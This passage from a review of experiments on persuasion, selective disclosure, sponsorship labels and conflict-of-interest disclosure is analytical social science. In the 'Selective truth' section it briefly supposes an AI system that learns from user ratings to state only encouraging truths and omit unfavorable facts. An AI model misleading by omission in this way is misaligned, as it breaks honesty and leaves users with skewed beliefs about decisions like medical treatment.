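Unlike the receivers in the experiments above, some receivers in *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022) had a reason to prefer one answer to another. The 464 subjects first took an intelligence test. In some treatments, the secret number was the receiver's own rank, from 1 (best) to 5, in a group with four earlier test-takers. In others, it was a rank with no meaning. The sender did not know what the number stood for, so he had no reason to be tactful. He could name any range that included the number.

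The researchers also varied whether the sender earned more from low or high guesses, so the same reasoning led to an unwelcome conclusion in one case and a flattering one in the other. If he earned more from low guesses, a receiver who heard "1 to 3" should have concluded that her rank was 3, the worst in the range. If he earned more from high guesses, a receiver who heard "3 to 5" should also have concluded that her rank was 3, but this was the best in the range.

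Receivers were significantly less skeptical when skepticism meant accepting a poor rank than when they had to make the same inference about a meaningless number. The worse the rank implied by the skeptical guess, the less often they made it. When the skeptical conclusion was flattering, they were about as skeptical as with meaningless numbers, perhaps because they were already reasoning as well as they could. So the error is partly motivated by a wish to avoid unpleasant conclusions. It also partly reflects ability, since receivers who scored higher on the intelligence test were more skeptical in general.

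Some of the difference may come from ordinary inference. A receiver who thinks she did well on the test has a reason to put more weight on the better ranks in a range, especially if she doubts that senders choose their ranges carefully. Receivers with a higher opinion of their performance were indeed less skeptical when skepticism was threatening and more skeptical when it was flattering. But that opinion may itself be wishful, and the experiment cannot fully separate wishful thinking from ordinary inference.

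Hagenbach and Saucet propose two explanations for motivated skepticism. A receiver might reach the skeptical conclusion and then talk herself out of it, or she might reason step by step and stop early because she dislikes where the reasoning is leading. Spelling out the reasoning could help a receiver who stopped early, but not one who had already reached the conclusion and rejected it.

### Films that critics have not seen

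Film studios sometimes keep a film from critics until its release. Jin and colleagues report that Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that studios do this with their weaker films and that moviegoers do not fully infer that such films tend to be worse. This matches the laboratory evidence, in a market where the senders are professionals with a lot of money at stake. However, box-office data cannot show whether a given moviegoer reasoned badly about the missing reviews or never noticed that they were missing.

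Sellers' choices about food labels follow a similar pattern. According to Montero and Sheth, Mathios (2000) found that makers of salad dressing almost always disclosed the fat content when it was low, about 60 percent of the time when it was medium and about 9 percent of the time when it was high. These rates are close to those for high, middle and low numbers in the laboratory. They show that sellers expected silence to help them, or at least not to hurt them, but they don't show whether buyers were misled. Few people who eat a salad dressing ever learn how much fat was in it, unlike moviegoers, who find out afterwards whether a film was bad.

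### Selective truth

Most real messages mention some facts and leave out others. Suppose five facts bear on whether a treatment is worth having, and each is independently as likely to be favorable as unfavorable. An adviser who never lies but wants the patient to choose the treatment mentions two facts, both favorable. If the patient assumes that he picked them without regard to whether they were favorable, she expects half of the other three to be favorable too, for a total of 3.5 favorable facts.

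If the adviser knows all five facts and always mentions every favorable one, the other three must be unfavorable and the total is 2. If he has only an 80 percent chance of knowing any given fact, each unmentioned fact still has a one-in-six chance of being favorable, and the patient should expect a total of 2.5. If he knows everything but has room for only two facts, and fills it with favorable ones whenever he can, the patient can infer only that at least two are favorable, and she should expect 2.9. He mentions the same two true facts in all three cases, so, as with the seller who showed one test score, the patient needs to know what he knew and how much he had room to say, as well as his motive.

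The same problem arises with an AI system trained not to state falsehoods. If its developers check only whether each sentence is true, the adviser's answer passes in all of these cases. The system may also come to favor encouraging true statements without anyone intending it, if users rate encouraging answers more highly and the developers train on those ratings. It would then resemble the sender in a disclosure experiment, who cannot lie but can leave things out. Those experiments found that many receivers underreact to what is missing.

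Checking for omissions is harder than checking for false statements because it requires a standard for what a complete answer would contain. Developers can sometimes set one, for example by requiring any answer about a drug to list its known serious side effects. If a user knows that the system always follows this rule and its answer lists none, she can infer that the drug has no known serious side effects. She could not infer this if the system mentioned side effects only when they were mild.

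## How people notice that someone is trying to persuade them

In the experiments on advice and cheap talk, the experimenters told receivers what the sender stood to gain. Outside the laboratory, receivers often have to work out for themselves that a message is strategic. Someone reading an online article about mattresses may not realize that a mattress company paid for it. If she takes the article for journalism, she has no reason to ask how often its author praises bad mattresses, even if she knows a lot about advertising.

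### The persuasion knowledge model

Most research on this step builds on *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, in which Friestad and Wright (1994) objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders. In their model, a person facing a persuasion attempt draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is about the subject of the message, such as mattresses. Agent knowledge is about the particular sender, including his character, aims and record. Persuasion knowledge is about persuasion in general: what persuaders want, which tactics they use, how effective and fair those tactics are, and how to cope with them.

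The model's central idea is that a message changes meaning once the receiver recognizes it as a tactic. Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that a jacket suits her. At first she takes this as his opinion of the jacket, but when she remembers that assistants flatter customers to make sales, she takes it as evidence of what he is trying to do. She might discount the compliment, ignore it, leave the shop, or decide that he is probably right anyway. Friestad and Wright call all of these responses coping, so recognizing a tactic does not have to lead to resistance.

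### When suspicion arises

People often have persuasion knowledge but fail to use it. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that whether they use it depends on how easily a selling motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare.

Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* describes an experiment in which a salesperson flattered a customer either before she decided to buy, when the motive was obvious, or after she had bought, when it was less so. Participants judged the salesperson's sincerity either as the customer, who was busy with the conversation and the purchase, or as an observer. Both customers and observers were suspicious of flattery before the purchase. When it came afterwards, observers still tended to suspect a motive, but customers were more likely to believe the compliment was sincere.

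Besides being busier than observers, customers are the ones being complimented, and people like to believe compliments. But reminding customers of persuasion motives, in a way unrelated to the sale, made them more suspicious. That suggests they could have seen through the flattery but hadn't thought about the salesperson's motives. Campbell and Kirmani propose that people form a first impression automatically ("he seems nice") and correct it for ulterior motives only if they have attention left over. If so, people with the most at stake are often the least likely to notice that someone is trying to persuade them.

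The experiment measured whether people became suspicious but did not test whether they were right to be. A salesperson who has already made the sale has less reason to flatter, so the customers who trusted the compliment that came after the sale may have judged it more accurately than the observers who doubted it.

Some people are also more watchful than others. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compares people who concentrate on avoiding losses with people who concentrate on making gains. The loss-avoiders were more on guard, and rated brands differently, when an advertiser's manipulative intent was hinted at but not obvious. The two groups rated brands alike when the intent was obvious and when nothing hinted at it. Prompting the gain-focused group to be suspicious removed the difference.

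### Labels on sponsored content

Labels such as "advertisement" are meant to show readers that someone is trying to persuade them, so that they don't have to work it out themselves. Regulators in Europe and the United States have pressed for them because a growing share of advertising looks like something else, such as an article on a news site, a product in a television show, or a recommendation by a popular YouTuber.

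Many people miss the labels on advertisements that imitate news articles. According to the watchdog group Truth in Advertising, studies typically find that fewer than one in four readers can identify such an advertisement. In an experiment described in Brandknew's *Consumers Can’t Tell Native Ads From Editorial Content*, 242 people read one and then a real news story, and had to say which was which. Only 17 (7 percent) recognized the advertisement as a paid message. Readers were seven times as likely to recognize it when the label used words like "advertising" or "sponsored content" as when it said "brand voice" or "presented by", but that ratio is very rough because only 17 people succeeded.

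*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 57 data sets comparing labeled with unlabeled content to estimate the average effect of labels. *Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Pan, Blut and colleagues, 2024) covers 251 papers on social media influencers, including some that tested labels. Both express effects as correlations. A correlation of 0.26 is roughly what one would see if 63 percent of people who saw a label recognized the advertising, compared with 37 percent of those who saw none.

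| Effect of a label on | All sponsored content (Eisend and colleagues) | Influencers' posts (Pan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion knowledge | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Attitude | −0.11 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Credibility | −0.13 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Intention to buy or act | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) |

(Eisend and colleagues measured recognition of the advertising and understanding of its intent separately, and the correlation was 0.26 for both. Their attitude figure is for the sponsored brand.)

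Labels clearly help people recognize advertising, but they affect opinions of the brand much less. Neither analysis finds a reliable effect on intentions or estimates the effect on actual purchases. One possible reason for the weaker reaction to influencers is that a label can make an influencer look honest, which offsets the suspicion it creates. Another is that people have become used to labels, which would fit Eisend and colleagues' finding that the harm to brands shrank over the years they covered. *Sponsored! (2026)*, a review of 46 experiments on influencers, also reports that labels improve people's understanding of advertising, but that they sometimes reduce persuasion, sometimes increase it and sometimes have no effect.

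The evidence does not fit well with the idea that effects on attitudes are small because few people notice labels. If only a tenth of readers see a label, even a strong reaction among them barely moves the average, so the effect should be larger among people who did notice it. When Eisend and colleagues separated out samples made up only of people who were aware of the label, its effect on recognition was much larger (0.40, compared with 0.21 elsewhere), but its effect on attitudes toward the brand was no larger (−0.08, compared with −0.11).

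The experiment *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children* shows the same split between recognizing advertising and responding to it. Of the 58 children whose video carried a disclosure, 28 remembered it afterwards. They scored 5.1 on recognizing the advertising, compared with 4.1 for children who forgot the disclosure and 3.6 for children who saw none. Children who remember a disclosure may have known more about advertising to begin with, so the gap between them and those who forgot could exaggerate the effect of noticing. But all the children who were shown the disclosure still averaged about 4.6, a point higher than those who saw none. Even so, the three groups liked the brand and wanted the product equally.

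Disclosure labels seem to work less well on young people. The average effect on recognition was 0.30 in studies of adults and 0.02 in studies of children and adolescents. In *This is Advertising!*, a notice shown for three or six seconds during a television program had no significant effect on whether adolescents recognized a product placement. *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents’ advertising literacy* reports on 3,136 adolescents, enough to detect small differences. The fullest disclosure raised their understanding of the advertiser's intent by a fifth of a standard deviation but did not change their critical attitude or their intention to buy.

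### Tactics that people trust

*Beyond Skepticism* (2017), a set of four studies by Isaac and Grayson, challenged researchers' long-held assumption that anyone who recognizes a tactic will think less of the person using it. Isaac and Grayson first asked more than 400 consumers about 20 advertising and sales tactics, according to Kellogg Insight's *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* (2017). The consumers thought well of some tactics, such as promising to match competitors' prices or to refund dissatisfied customers, but distrusted others, such as announcing that an offer would last only a "limited time".

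Isaac and Grayson then asked one group of people to consider why a company might use a particular advertising approach, and another to think about what they look for in headphones. Both groups next saw an advertisement for headphones. The group that had thought about tactics liked the advertisement more than the other group did when it quoted favorable reviews by industry experts, but not when it used paid actors to give testimonials.

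This is roughly what a Bayesian would expect. A refund promise costs more to a seller whose products are bad, because buyers return more of them. If 80 percent of sellers with good products offer refunds and only 40 percent of sellers with bad ones do, the offer should raise a buyer's belief that the product is good from 0.5 to 0.67, even if she knows it is meant to make her buy. Any seller can say "limited time" for free. A buyer who thinks about why a seller chose his tactic can therefore trust him more or less, depending on which other sellers would have chosen it.

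The older assumption may have come partly from how researchers asked their questions, since they often prompted participants to think about manipulation and then measured their distrust. In three experiments with more than 2,500 participants, *Priming Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2020) showed that such one-sided prompts can affect skepticism differently from prompts that mention both good and bad motives. This matters for interpreting *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis by Eisend and Tarrahi, which found that persuasion knowledge usually leads to more coping and less favorable evaluations, though results vary considerably between studies.

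### A fall in persuasion is not yet correct discounting

The persuasion knowledge model predicts that a person who recognizes a tactic will think differently about the message, and perhaps resent the sender, but it does not specify what she should end up believing. In *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, Isaac and Calder (2025) likewise conclude that the field has been better at demonstrating effects than at building theory to explain them.

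Suppose half of all mattresses are good. Independent reviewers praise 80 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones, so a mattress they praise is good with probability 0.8. Sponsored reviewers praise 90 percent of the good ones and 60 percent of the bad ones, so a mattress they praise is good with probability 0.6. If half of reviewers are sponsored and a reader can't tell which, the reader should believe that a praised mattress is good with probability 0.68.

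When a reader learns that a favorable review is sponsored, her belief should end at 0.6. It should fall by 0.2 if she had assumed the review was independent, by 0.08 if she had thought the odds of sponsorship were even, and not at all if she had already assumed it was an advertisement. If a sponsorship label changes nobody's belief, everyone may have missed it, noticed it but ignored it, or already made the right correction.

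A large fall in her belief is also weak evidence that she discounted the praise correctly. If the label annoys her so much that her belief drops to 0.4, she is as far from the correct answer of 0.6 as a reader who never saw the label and stayed at 0.8. She is treating the praise as bad news, although sponsored praise in this example is still mildly good news.

Labels should also change how a Bayesian reader treats reviews without them. If every sponsored review carries a label, unlabeled praise warrants a belief of 0.8 and labeled praise 0.6. Sponsored reviewers write 60 percent of all favorable reviews here, so her average belief in praised mattresses is still 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. Reliable labels therefore shift trust from sponsored reviews to unsponsored ones without lowering the average. A comparison of people who see a label with people who don't can detect this shift only if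 the second group knows that sponsored items carry labels.

Some of the results on sponsorship labels look more like resentment than inference. A Bayesian reader reaches the same belief whether she learns of the sponsorship before or after she reads the message. Eisend and colleagues found that labels shown afterwards had an average effect of −0.35 on attitudes toward the brand and −0.42 on credibility, compared with −0.05 and −0.01 for labels shown earlier. People understood the persuasive intent about equally well in both cases, but they may have felt tricked when they found out late. The comparison is between different studies, so other differences between them could contribute, and only 17 of the estimates for brand attitudes and 15 for credibility involve late labels.

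Eisend and colleagues also tried to work out how labels affect attitudes. Recognizing that something is an advertisement mainly made people remember the brand better, with no clear effect on how much they liked it. People who understood that the advertisement was meant to influence them tended to like the brand less. This analysis relies on correlations between people's answers, and people who already dislike a brand may be quicker to see manipulation in its advertising. But the result fits Campbell and Kirmani's finding that thinking about motives makes people suspicious more than knowing about tactics does.

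### Constant vigilance or a default to believe?

These studies are part of a broader dispute about whether people routinely check what others tell them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that they do. They reason that speakers often gain by misleading listeners, so listeners who could not protect themselves would lose by listening and would eventually stop. Since people talk all the time, they must be able to adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average.

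People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust one another. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking through a crowd. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also watch where others are going, mostly without being aware of it, and pay closer attention when someone behaves oddly. Hugo Mercier, one of those colleagues, later argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than commonly thought and that most propaganda and advertising fail to change minds.

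In the 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people automatically accept what they hear and reject it only afterwards, with effort. In a typical experiment, participants read made-up definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Participants distracted while processing "false" tended to remember the statement as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is not. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran similar experiments with statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues add that people must already be monitoring their situation if they become critical only when it calls for it.

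The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people believe others by default until something, such as an obvious motive to lie, makes them suspicious. His evidence comes largely from experiments in which people watch a speaker and judge whether the speaker is lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined the results of such experiments and found that people were right 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They accepted 61 percent of truths and caught 47 percent of lies.

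People this poor at detecting lies often do best to believe everyone. If nine speakers in ten are honest, someone who relied on her own judgment, with these detection rates, would be right about 60 percent of the time, while someone who believed everybody would be right 90 percent. Even the statements the first listener judged to be lies would be true 88 percent of the time. *The Evolution of Testimony (2013)* draws on this research to argue, in reply to Sperber and colleagues, that people can rely on what they hear mainly because most speakers are honest, and that listeners' vigilance contributes little.

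The two sides rely on evidence about different cues. In lie-detection experiments, people usually have only a stranger's words and manner to judge by, and these help them little. The experiments don't show that people neglect a speaker's interests when they know them, and participants in the study by Oktar and colleagues plainly took bonuses into account. Interests are also much more informative than manner. If a motive to lie means that only three speakers in ten are honest, a listener who disbelieves all of them is right 70 percent of the time, while one who relies on their manner is right about half the time.

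Vigilance best explains why people's trust responds to visible motives, and why a reminder can make them suspicious. A default to believe explains why more than nine in ten readers don't recognize an advertisement that looks like a news article. Levine allows for triggers that break the default, and Sperber and colleagues allow vigilance to be so low that people are unaware of it, so the two positions are closer in practice than their names suggest. On either account, a sender who wants to be believed has a reason to remove cues that would make people suspicious. Trusting what looks like a news article is sensible while most such articles are journalism, but it becomes less sensible as more of them are paid for.

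## What happens when conflicts of interest are disclosed

An adviser has a conflict of interest if he gains when his client chooses one option over another. A doctor may receive a fee for every patient he enrolls in a drug trial, and a financial adviser may earn a commission on the fund he recommends. Regulators and professional bodies often require advisers to disclose such conflicts, assuming that clients will then discount the advice. The receiver learns about a motive from a disclosure, as she does from a sponsorship label, but she still has to work out the adviser's policy. Disclosure can also change that policy, because the adviser usually knows, before he decides what to say, that he will have to disclose.

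### Coins and houses

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested disclosure in two experiments, published in 2005 and 2011. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the fullest account. In the coin experiment, 147 Carnegie Mellon students acted as advisers or receivers. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, receivers read an adviser's suggested value, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and estimated its value. A receiver earned $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse estimate, and nothing for one off by more than $5.

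Some advisers earned the same amounts for accurate estimates. The others earned more the further the receiver overestimated, up to $5.50 when her estimate was more than $5 too high. In one group with these conflicted advisers, receivers could read how the adviser was paid in a note in large bold type under each suggestion, while receivers in the other group were told nothing about it.

In the house experiment, 261 people had a more familiar task, estimating what four houses in Pittsburgh had sold for. Receivers got a photograph, a map and details such as the floor area. Advisers also knew the tax-assessed value and the prices of comparable houses. Each receiver kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers who had to disclose their conflict of interest copied out the statement by hand.

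| | Average advice | Receivers' average estimate | Receiver's earnings per round | Adviser's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins (true average $18.16) | | | | |
| No conflict | $16.48 | $14.21 | $1.64 | $1.69 |
| Hidden conflict | $20.16 | $16.81 | $1.59 | $1.50 |
| Disclosed conflict | $24.16 | $18.14 | $1.25 | $1.86 |
| Houses (true average $190,384) | | | | |
| No conflict | $204,331 | $202,529 | $1.86 | $1.86 |
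| Hidden conflict | $236,138 | $221,209 | $1.37 | $2.67 |
| Disclosed conflict | $255,394 | $229,605 | $0.87 | $2.98 |

(Some unconflicted advisers in the house experiment disclosed that they had no conflict. The table shows those who did not, but the results were nearly identical.)

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more when they had to disclose it. All advisers gave a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate, so Cain could compare what they believed with what they said. In the coin experiment, advisers with a hidden conflict exaggerated by $3.32 on average, and those with a disclosed conflict by $7.10. In the house experiment, the figures were $31,351 and $51,562.

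Receivers earned 36 percent less with disclosure in the house experiment and 21 percent less in the coin experiment, though the coin result narrowly missed statistical significance. Advisers earned more with disclosure in both experiments, but neither gain was statistically significant.

### Extra exaggeration and extra discounting

Suppose an adviser overstates the truth by B and the receiver subtracts D, so that her estimate is B − D too high. If disclosure adds ΔB to the overstatement and ΔD to the discount, her new error is

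(B + ΔB) − (D + ΔD) = (B − D) + (ΔB − ΔD).

A receiver who overestimates to begin with is therefore worse off on average if the added bias exceeds the added discount.

In the house experiment, the advice receivers got averaged about $232,400 when the conflict was hidden and $255,200 when it was disclosed. (The first figure is lower than in the table because some advice went to two receivers.) Disclosure added $22,800 to the overstatement, but the average discount rose by only $14,400, from $11,200 to $25,600, so estimates ended up $8,400 higher.

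Receivers responded sensibly to the disclosure, removing 40 percent of the overstatement when they knew about the conflict and 27 percent when they did not. If advisers had not changed their advice, removing 40 percent would have lowered the average error from $30,800 to $25,400. But advisers exaggerated more after disclosure, so receivers would have had to remove 52 percent to do as well as they had without it. Disclosure therefore hurt receivers in this experiment because they underestimated how much more advisers would exaggerate. The $8,400 rise in estimates was not statistically significant by itself, although the fall in earnings was.

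The coin experiment is harder to explain this way. Advisers without a conflict undervalued the jars, so some exaggeration brought the advice closer to the truth. Receivers' estimates averaged $1.35 too low when the conflict was hidden and 2 cents too low when it was disclosed. But their typical error grew from $5.14 to $6.69 with disclosure, because some receivers discounted the advice far too much and others far too little. Disclosure can therefore hurt individual receivers even when the group's average is accurate.

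The earlier model of a sender who exaggerates to a partly credulous audience predicts this kind of harm. Suppose a disclosure lowers the credulous share of his audience from a half to a quarter. If he wants the average estimate to be 5 too high, he now exaggerates by 20 instead of 10. The average error stays at 5, but the average squared error doubles from 50 to 100, and all of it comes from the people who are still credulous. In both experiments, estimates varied more with disclosure, as the model predicts, but the increases were not statistically significant.

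### Why advisers exaggerate more

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) offers two explanations for the advisers' behavior. One is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser expects the receiver to discount his advice and inflates it to compensate. The other is moral licensing, in which he feels freer to mislead her because she has been warned.

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) summarizes tests of strategic exaggeration and moral licensing. Among advisers who changed their advice in response to disclosure, many made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they feared receivers would dismiss an obvious exaggeration. The evidence for moral licensing was clearer. People judged deliberately misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had first disclosed the conflict of interest.

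In later experiments, advisers often reacted this way, but not always. Sah repeated Cain and colleagues' house experiment and again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they had to disclose. She found little or no sign that receivers gave higher estimates, made larger errors or discounted more. But when she combined her data with the original data, receivers earned less with disclosure. By contrast, in a 2017 experiment on financial advice, disclosure neither increased advisers' exaggeration nor harmed clients, and it reduced advisers' earnings. That experiment had only 65 adviser-client pairs, so it could easily have missed a moderate increase in exaggeration.

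Differences in advisers' norms may explain some of the disagreement. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure could make advice either more or less biased. It reminded advisers of the norms of their setting, so its effect depended on whether they thought the norm was to put clients first or to look after themselves. The coin-jar experiment may exaggerate how doctors or lawyers would react to disclosure, because they have a professional code to remind them of the client's interests and the students giving advice in the experiment did not.

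Concern for their reputation might also restrain advisers. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, tested this with 72 people and another set of coin jars. Advisers earned 75 cents each time a receiver chose them and another 50 cents if the receiver then picked jar A over jar B. Receivers rated their advisers from one to five stars, and later receivers saw the average rating before choosing an adviser. Advisers systematically favored jar A only when their conflict of interest was disclosed, and receivers did not fully correct for this bias. Receivers who expect self-serving advice may not punish it with a bad rating, so disclosure could weaken a restraint that was already working. The experiment had only three sessions per treatment, so the result needs repeating.

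### Why receivers discount too little

One likely cause is anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and adjust away from it too little. Cain describes an experiment in which he and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people lived in the United States (281 million). Each student first saw a suggestion that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestions came from someone who was trying to make them answer too high, or too low. Others read that the numbers were random, or that their source might have had some unspecified aim. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference, even though accurate answers improved a student's chance of winning $100.

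Anchoring cannot be the full explanation, since receivers in the house experiment more than doubled their discount when they learned of the conflict. They knew the adviser's motive but not whether he typically added $5,000 or $50,000. To estimate that amount, they would have had to judge how the disclosure itself had affected him.

An unbiased second opinion can supply some of this missing information. In another experiment by Cain and colleagues, people who got advice from a single conflicted adviser took it nearly at face value, with or without disclosure. They gave it less weight when they could compare it with advice from someone who had no conflict. But Loewenstein and colleagues explain that this worked only when receivers got both pieces of advice at the same time and knew which adviser had the conflict, and when the conflicted advice was clearly biased.

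Second opinions may affect advisers in the same way as disclosure. In *Second Thoughts on Second Opinions*, Sah and Loewenstein report that advisers with a conflict of interest gave worse advice when they knew the receiver would consult someone else.

Some receivers draw the opposite conclusion from the one regulators intend, because being paid for an opinion may make someone seem like an expert. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that when a blog post disclosed a conflict, readers trusted the blogger's expertise more and found him more persuasive. The effect weakened when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. A payment can be evidence of expertise, since companies may prefer to pay people who know their subject, but readers who consider only expertise overlook how the payment might affect the blogger's honesty.

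### Following advice that one distrusts

A receiver can also discount advice correctly and still follow it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain asked pairs of strangers in Pittsburgh to take part in a lottery. The receiver chose between two dice, each with a prize for every number. Die A had clearly better prizes, and in a pilot test 98 percent of people preferred it. Both adviser and receiver could see all the prizes. Conflicted advisers got to roll a die themselves only if the receiver chose die B, and most of them recommended die B.

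When the adviser kept his conflict of interest secret, 53 percent of receivers who heard his bad advice followed it. When he disclosed the conflict, 81 percent did, although they trusted him less and were less pleased with their choice. The effect persisted in a second experiment with larger prizes, up to $50, where disclosure raised compliance from 36 to 82 percent.

These receivers did not need the advice to learn anything about the dice. They said they felt uncomfortable turning the adviser down and under pressure to help him. The disclosure had told them that he would get nothing if they refused, so it worked like a request for a favor. Disclosure made them more suspicious, though an observer who saw only their choices would conclude that it had made them more credulous.

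Further experiments by Sah and colleagues varied the social pressure. When the adviser disclosed his conflict in person, 92 percent of receivers followed his bad advice. When the experimenters disclosed it in a note instead, 72 percent followed the advice if the note said the adviser knew about the disclosure, and 47 percent if it said he did not. In another experiment, 88 percent of receivers followed the advice while the adviser watched, but 50 percent stuck with that choice after he had left and they could reconsider.

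Deciding in private reduced the pressure but did not remove it. Among receivers who made their only decision after the adviser had left, 15 percent followed bad advice when he had not disclosed his conflict of interest and 59 percent when he had. They knew that he would later learn whether he had earned his reward, so they may still have felt responsible for whether he got it.

The same experiments offer only weak evidence that disclosure made the advice worse. In the three that compared disclosure with secrecy, the share of conflicted advisers who recommended die B was 88 percent with disclosure and 77 percent without it in the first, 88 and 83 percent in the second, and 64 and 76 percent in the third. None of these differences was statistically significant. However, advisers could recommend only one die or the other, so they could not exaggerate by degrees as they could with a coin jar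 or a house.

A patient may also follow her doctor's advice for fear of seeming to accuse him. If he tells her that he earns a fee for enrolling patients in a trial and she then declines to join, he may conclude that she thinks he is corrupt. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2019), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, studied this fear in three experiments in which people listened to a recorded doctor and imagined being his patient. Disclosure made them trust him less and worry more about what he would think if they refused. It reduced their willingness to follow his advice in two experiments and had no clear effect on it in the other.

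When the adviser was there in person, disclosing a conflict of interest made people more likely to follow the advice. On a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island, a researcher offered passengers $5 for completing a short survey. They could take the money or enter a lottery that paid between $0 and $10, with an average of $4.72. Only 8 percent chose the lottery when he gave no advice. That rose to 20 percent when he recommended it, and to 42 percent when he recommended it after disclosing that he would get a small bonus if they chose it. Mentioning that the lottery was risky did not have this effect, so the longer conversation alone did not explain the increase.

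People imagining a situation may underestimate how awkward refusing would be, so the ferry experiment is better evidence of how people behave in person. But choosing the lottery cost passengers only 28 cents on average, so the experiment does not show that patients would accept a worse treatment to avoid offending a doctor.

### Good advice that people discount too much

A conflict of interest gives an adviser a reason to mislead, but his advice may still be good. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments. In the first, 374 participants chose between two "portfolios", which were lotteries with average prizes worth $17 and $13. An adviser always recommended the better one. He told some participants that he would also get a $10 bonus if they followed his recommendation.

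This disclosure lowered the share who chose the better portfolio from 93 to 85 percent and raised the share who wanted a different adviser for a later decision from 14 to 33 percent. Both effects appeared even among participants who could see every possible outcome. The advice gave them no new information about the portfolios, so learning of the bonus should not have changed their choice. Some of them rejected the better portfolio, apparently because they disliked the adviser's motive.

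Wanting to replace the adviser is easier to defend, because although his interests happened to match the client's this time, the bonus might be attached to the worse portfolio next time. Sah and Feiler found that people were less inclined to penalize an adviser when they learned that his conflict was beyond his control. This fits their view that people treat a conflict as evidence of bad character. Treating the two kinds of conflict differently could also be reasonable, if advisers who seek out conflicts are more selfish than those whose employers impose them.

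Disclosure can also increase trust in an adviser by revealing that his advice costs him money. Sah and Feiler describe an emergency-room doctor who refused to order an unnecessary scan for a teenage girl and told her father, who could not otherwise have known, that he would have earned more by ordering it. Sah and Feiler later found in experiments that such disclosures make people distrust an adviser for having a conflict but trust him more for resisting it; either effect can be larger.

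Professionals can overcorrect too. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) asked physicians to judge summaries of hypothetical drug trials that varied in rigor and funding source. The physicians marked down industry-funded trials whether or not they were rigorous. Some skepticism about industry funding makes sense, but a rigorous design limits how much a sponsor can influence the result.

For example, suppose that half of all new drugs work, and that any trial gives a favorable result for 80 percent of them. Loose trials also give a favorable result for 20 percent of useless drugs when the funding is independent and 60 percent when a company pays. In rigorous trials, those rates are 5 and 10 percent. After a favorable result from a loose trial, learning that a company paid for it should lower a physician's belief that the drug works from 0.80 to 0.57. If the trial was rigorous, her belief should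 fall only from 0.94 to 0.89. A physician who discounts both results equally must be wrong about at least one of them.

### When disclosure helps, does nothing or backfires

Disclosure is most likely to help when advisers can avoid the conflict and would be embarrassed to admit it. It does little when receivers ignore it and advisers behave as before. It tends to backfire when advisers cannot avoid the conflict and can exaggerate freely, especially if receivers have little information of their own or have to refuse the advice in person.

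In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) showed how much the option to avoid a conflict matters. Advisers knew how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled. Receivers saw only nine dots and earned $5 if their estimate was within 10 of the right number. In the first experiment, every adviser had a conflict, because he earned money only if the receiver's estimate was too high. Advisers overstated the number by 29 on average without disclosure and by 92 with it. The share of receivers who came within 10 fell from 27.5 to 13 percent with disclosure, though with 97 pairs the drop was not quite statistically significant.

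Receivers said they trusted the advice less after the disclosure, yet their estimates were on average 100 too high, even higher than the advice. Individual estimates varied enormously, so a few extreme ones may explain the high average. The result still shows that a receiver can report distrust without knowing how to use it to improve an estimate.

In the next experiment, advisers chose between earning $10 if the receiver's estimate was at least 100 dots too high and earning $5 if it was accurate. Without disclosure, 63 percent chose the incentive to mislead. When they knew that the receiver would learn of their choice, only 33 percent did. The average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of receivers who came within 10 dots of the true number rose from 14 to 35 percent. A larger experiment with 248 pairs found a similar improvement, from 30 to 51 percent. These receivers benefited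 mainly because the advice was more honest, so they did not need to correct for bias any better.

Voluntary disclosure worked about as well. All the advisers who turned down the conflict told receivers so, and 55 percent of those who accepted it disclosed that they had. The experimenters told receivers whenever an adviser chose not to disclose, so the silence was hard to miss. Outside the laboratory, where silence is easier to overlook, advisers would have less reason to turn down the conflict.

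Cain and Banker (2020) caution against generalizing to medicine from experiments in which disclosure worked well. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying, whereas much medical bias is unintentional. Their objection applies to the dot experiments, where advisers knew the right answer and any overstatement was deliberate. A doctor who sincerely believes that a company's payments do not affect his judgment has less reason to refuse them.

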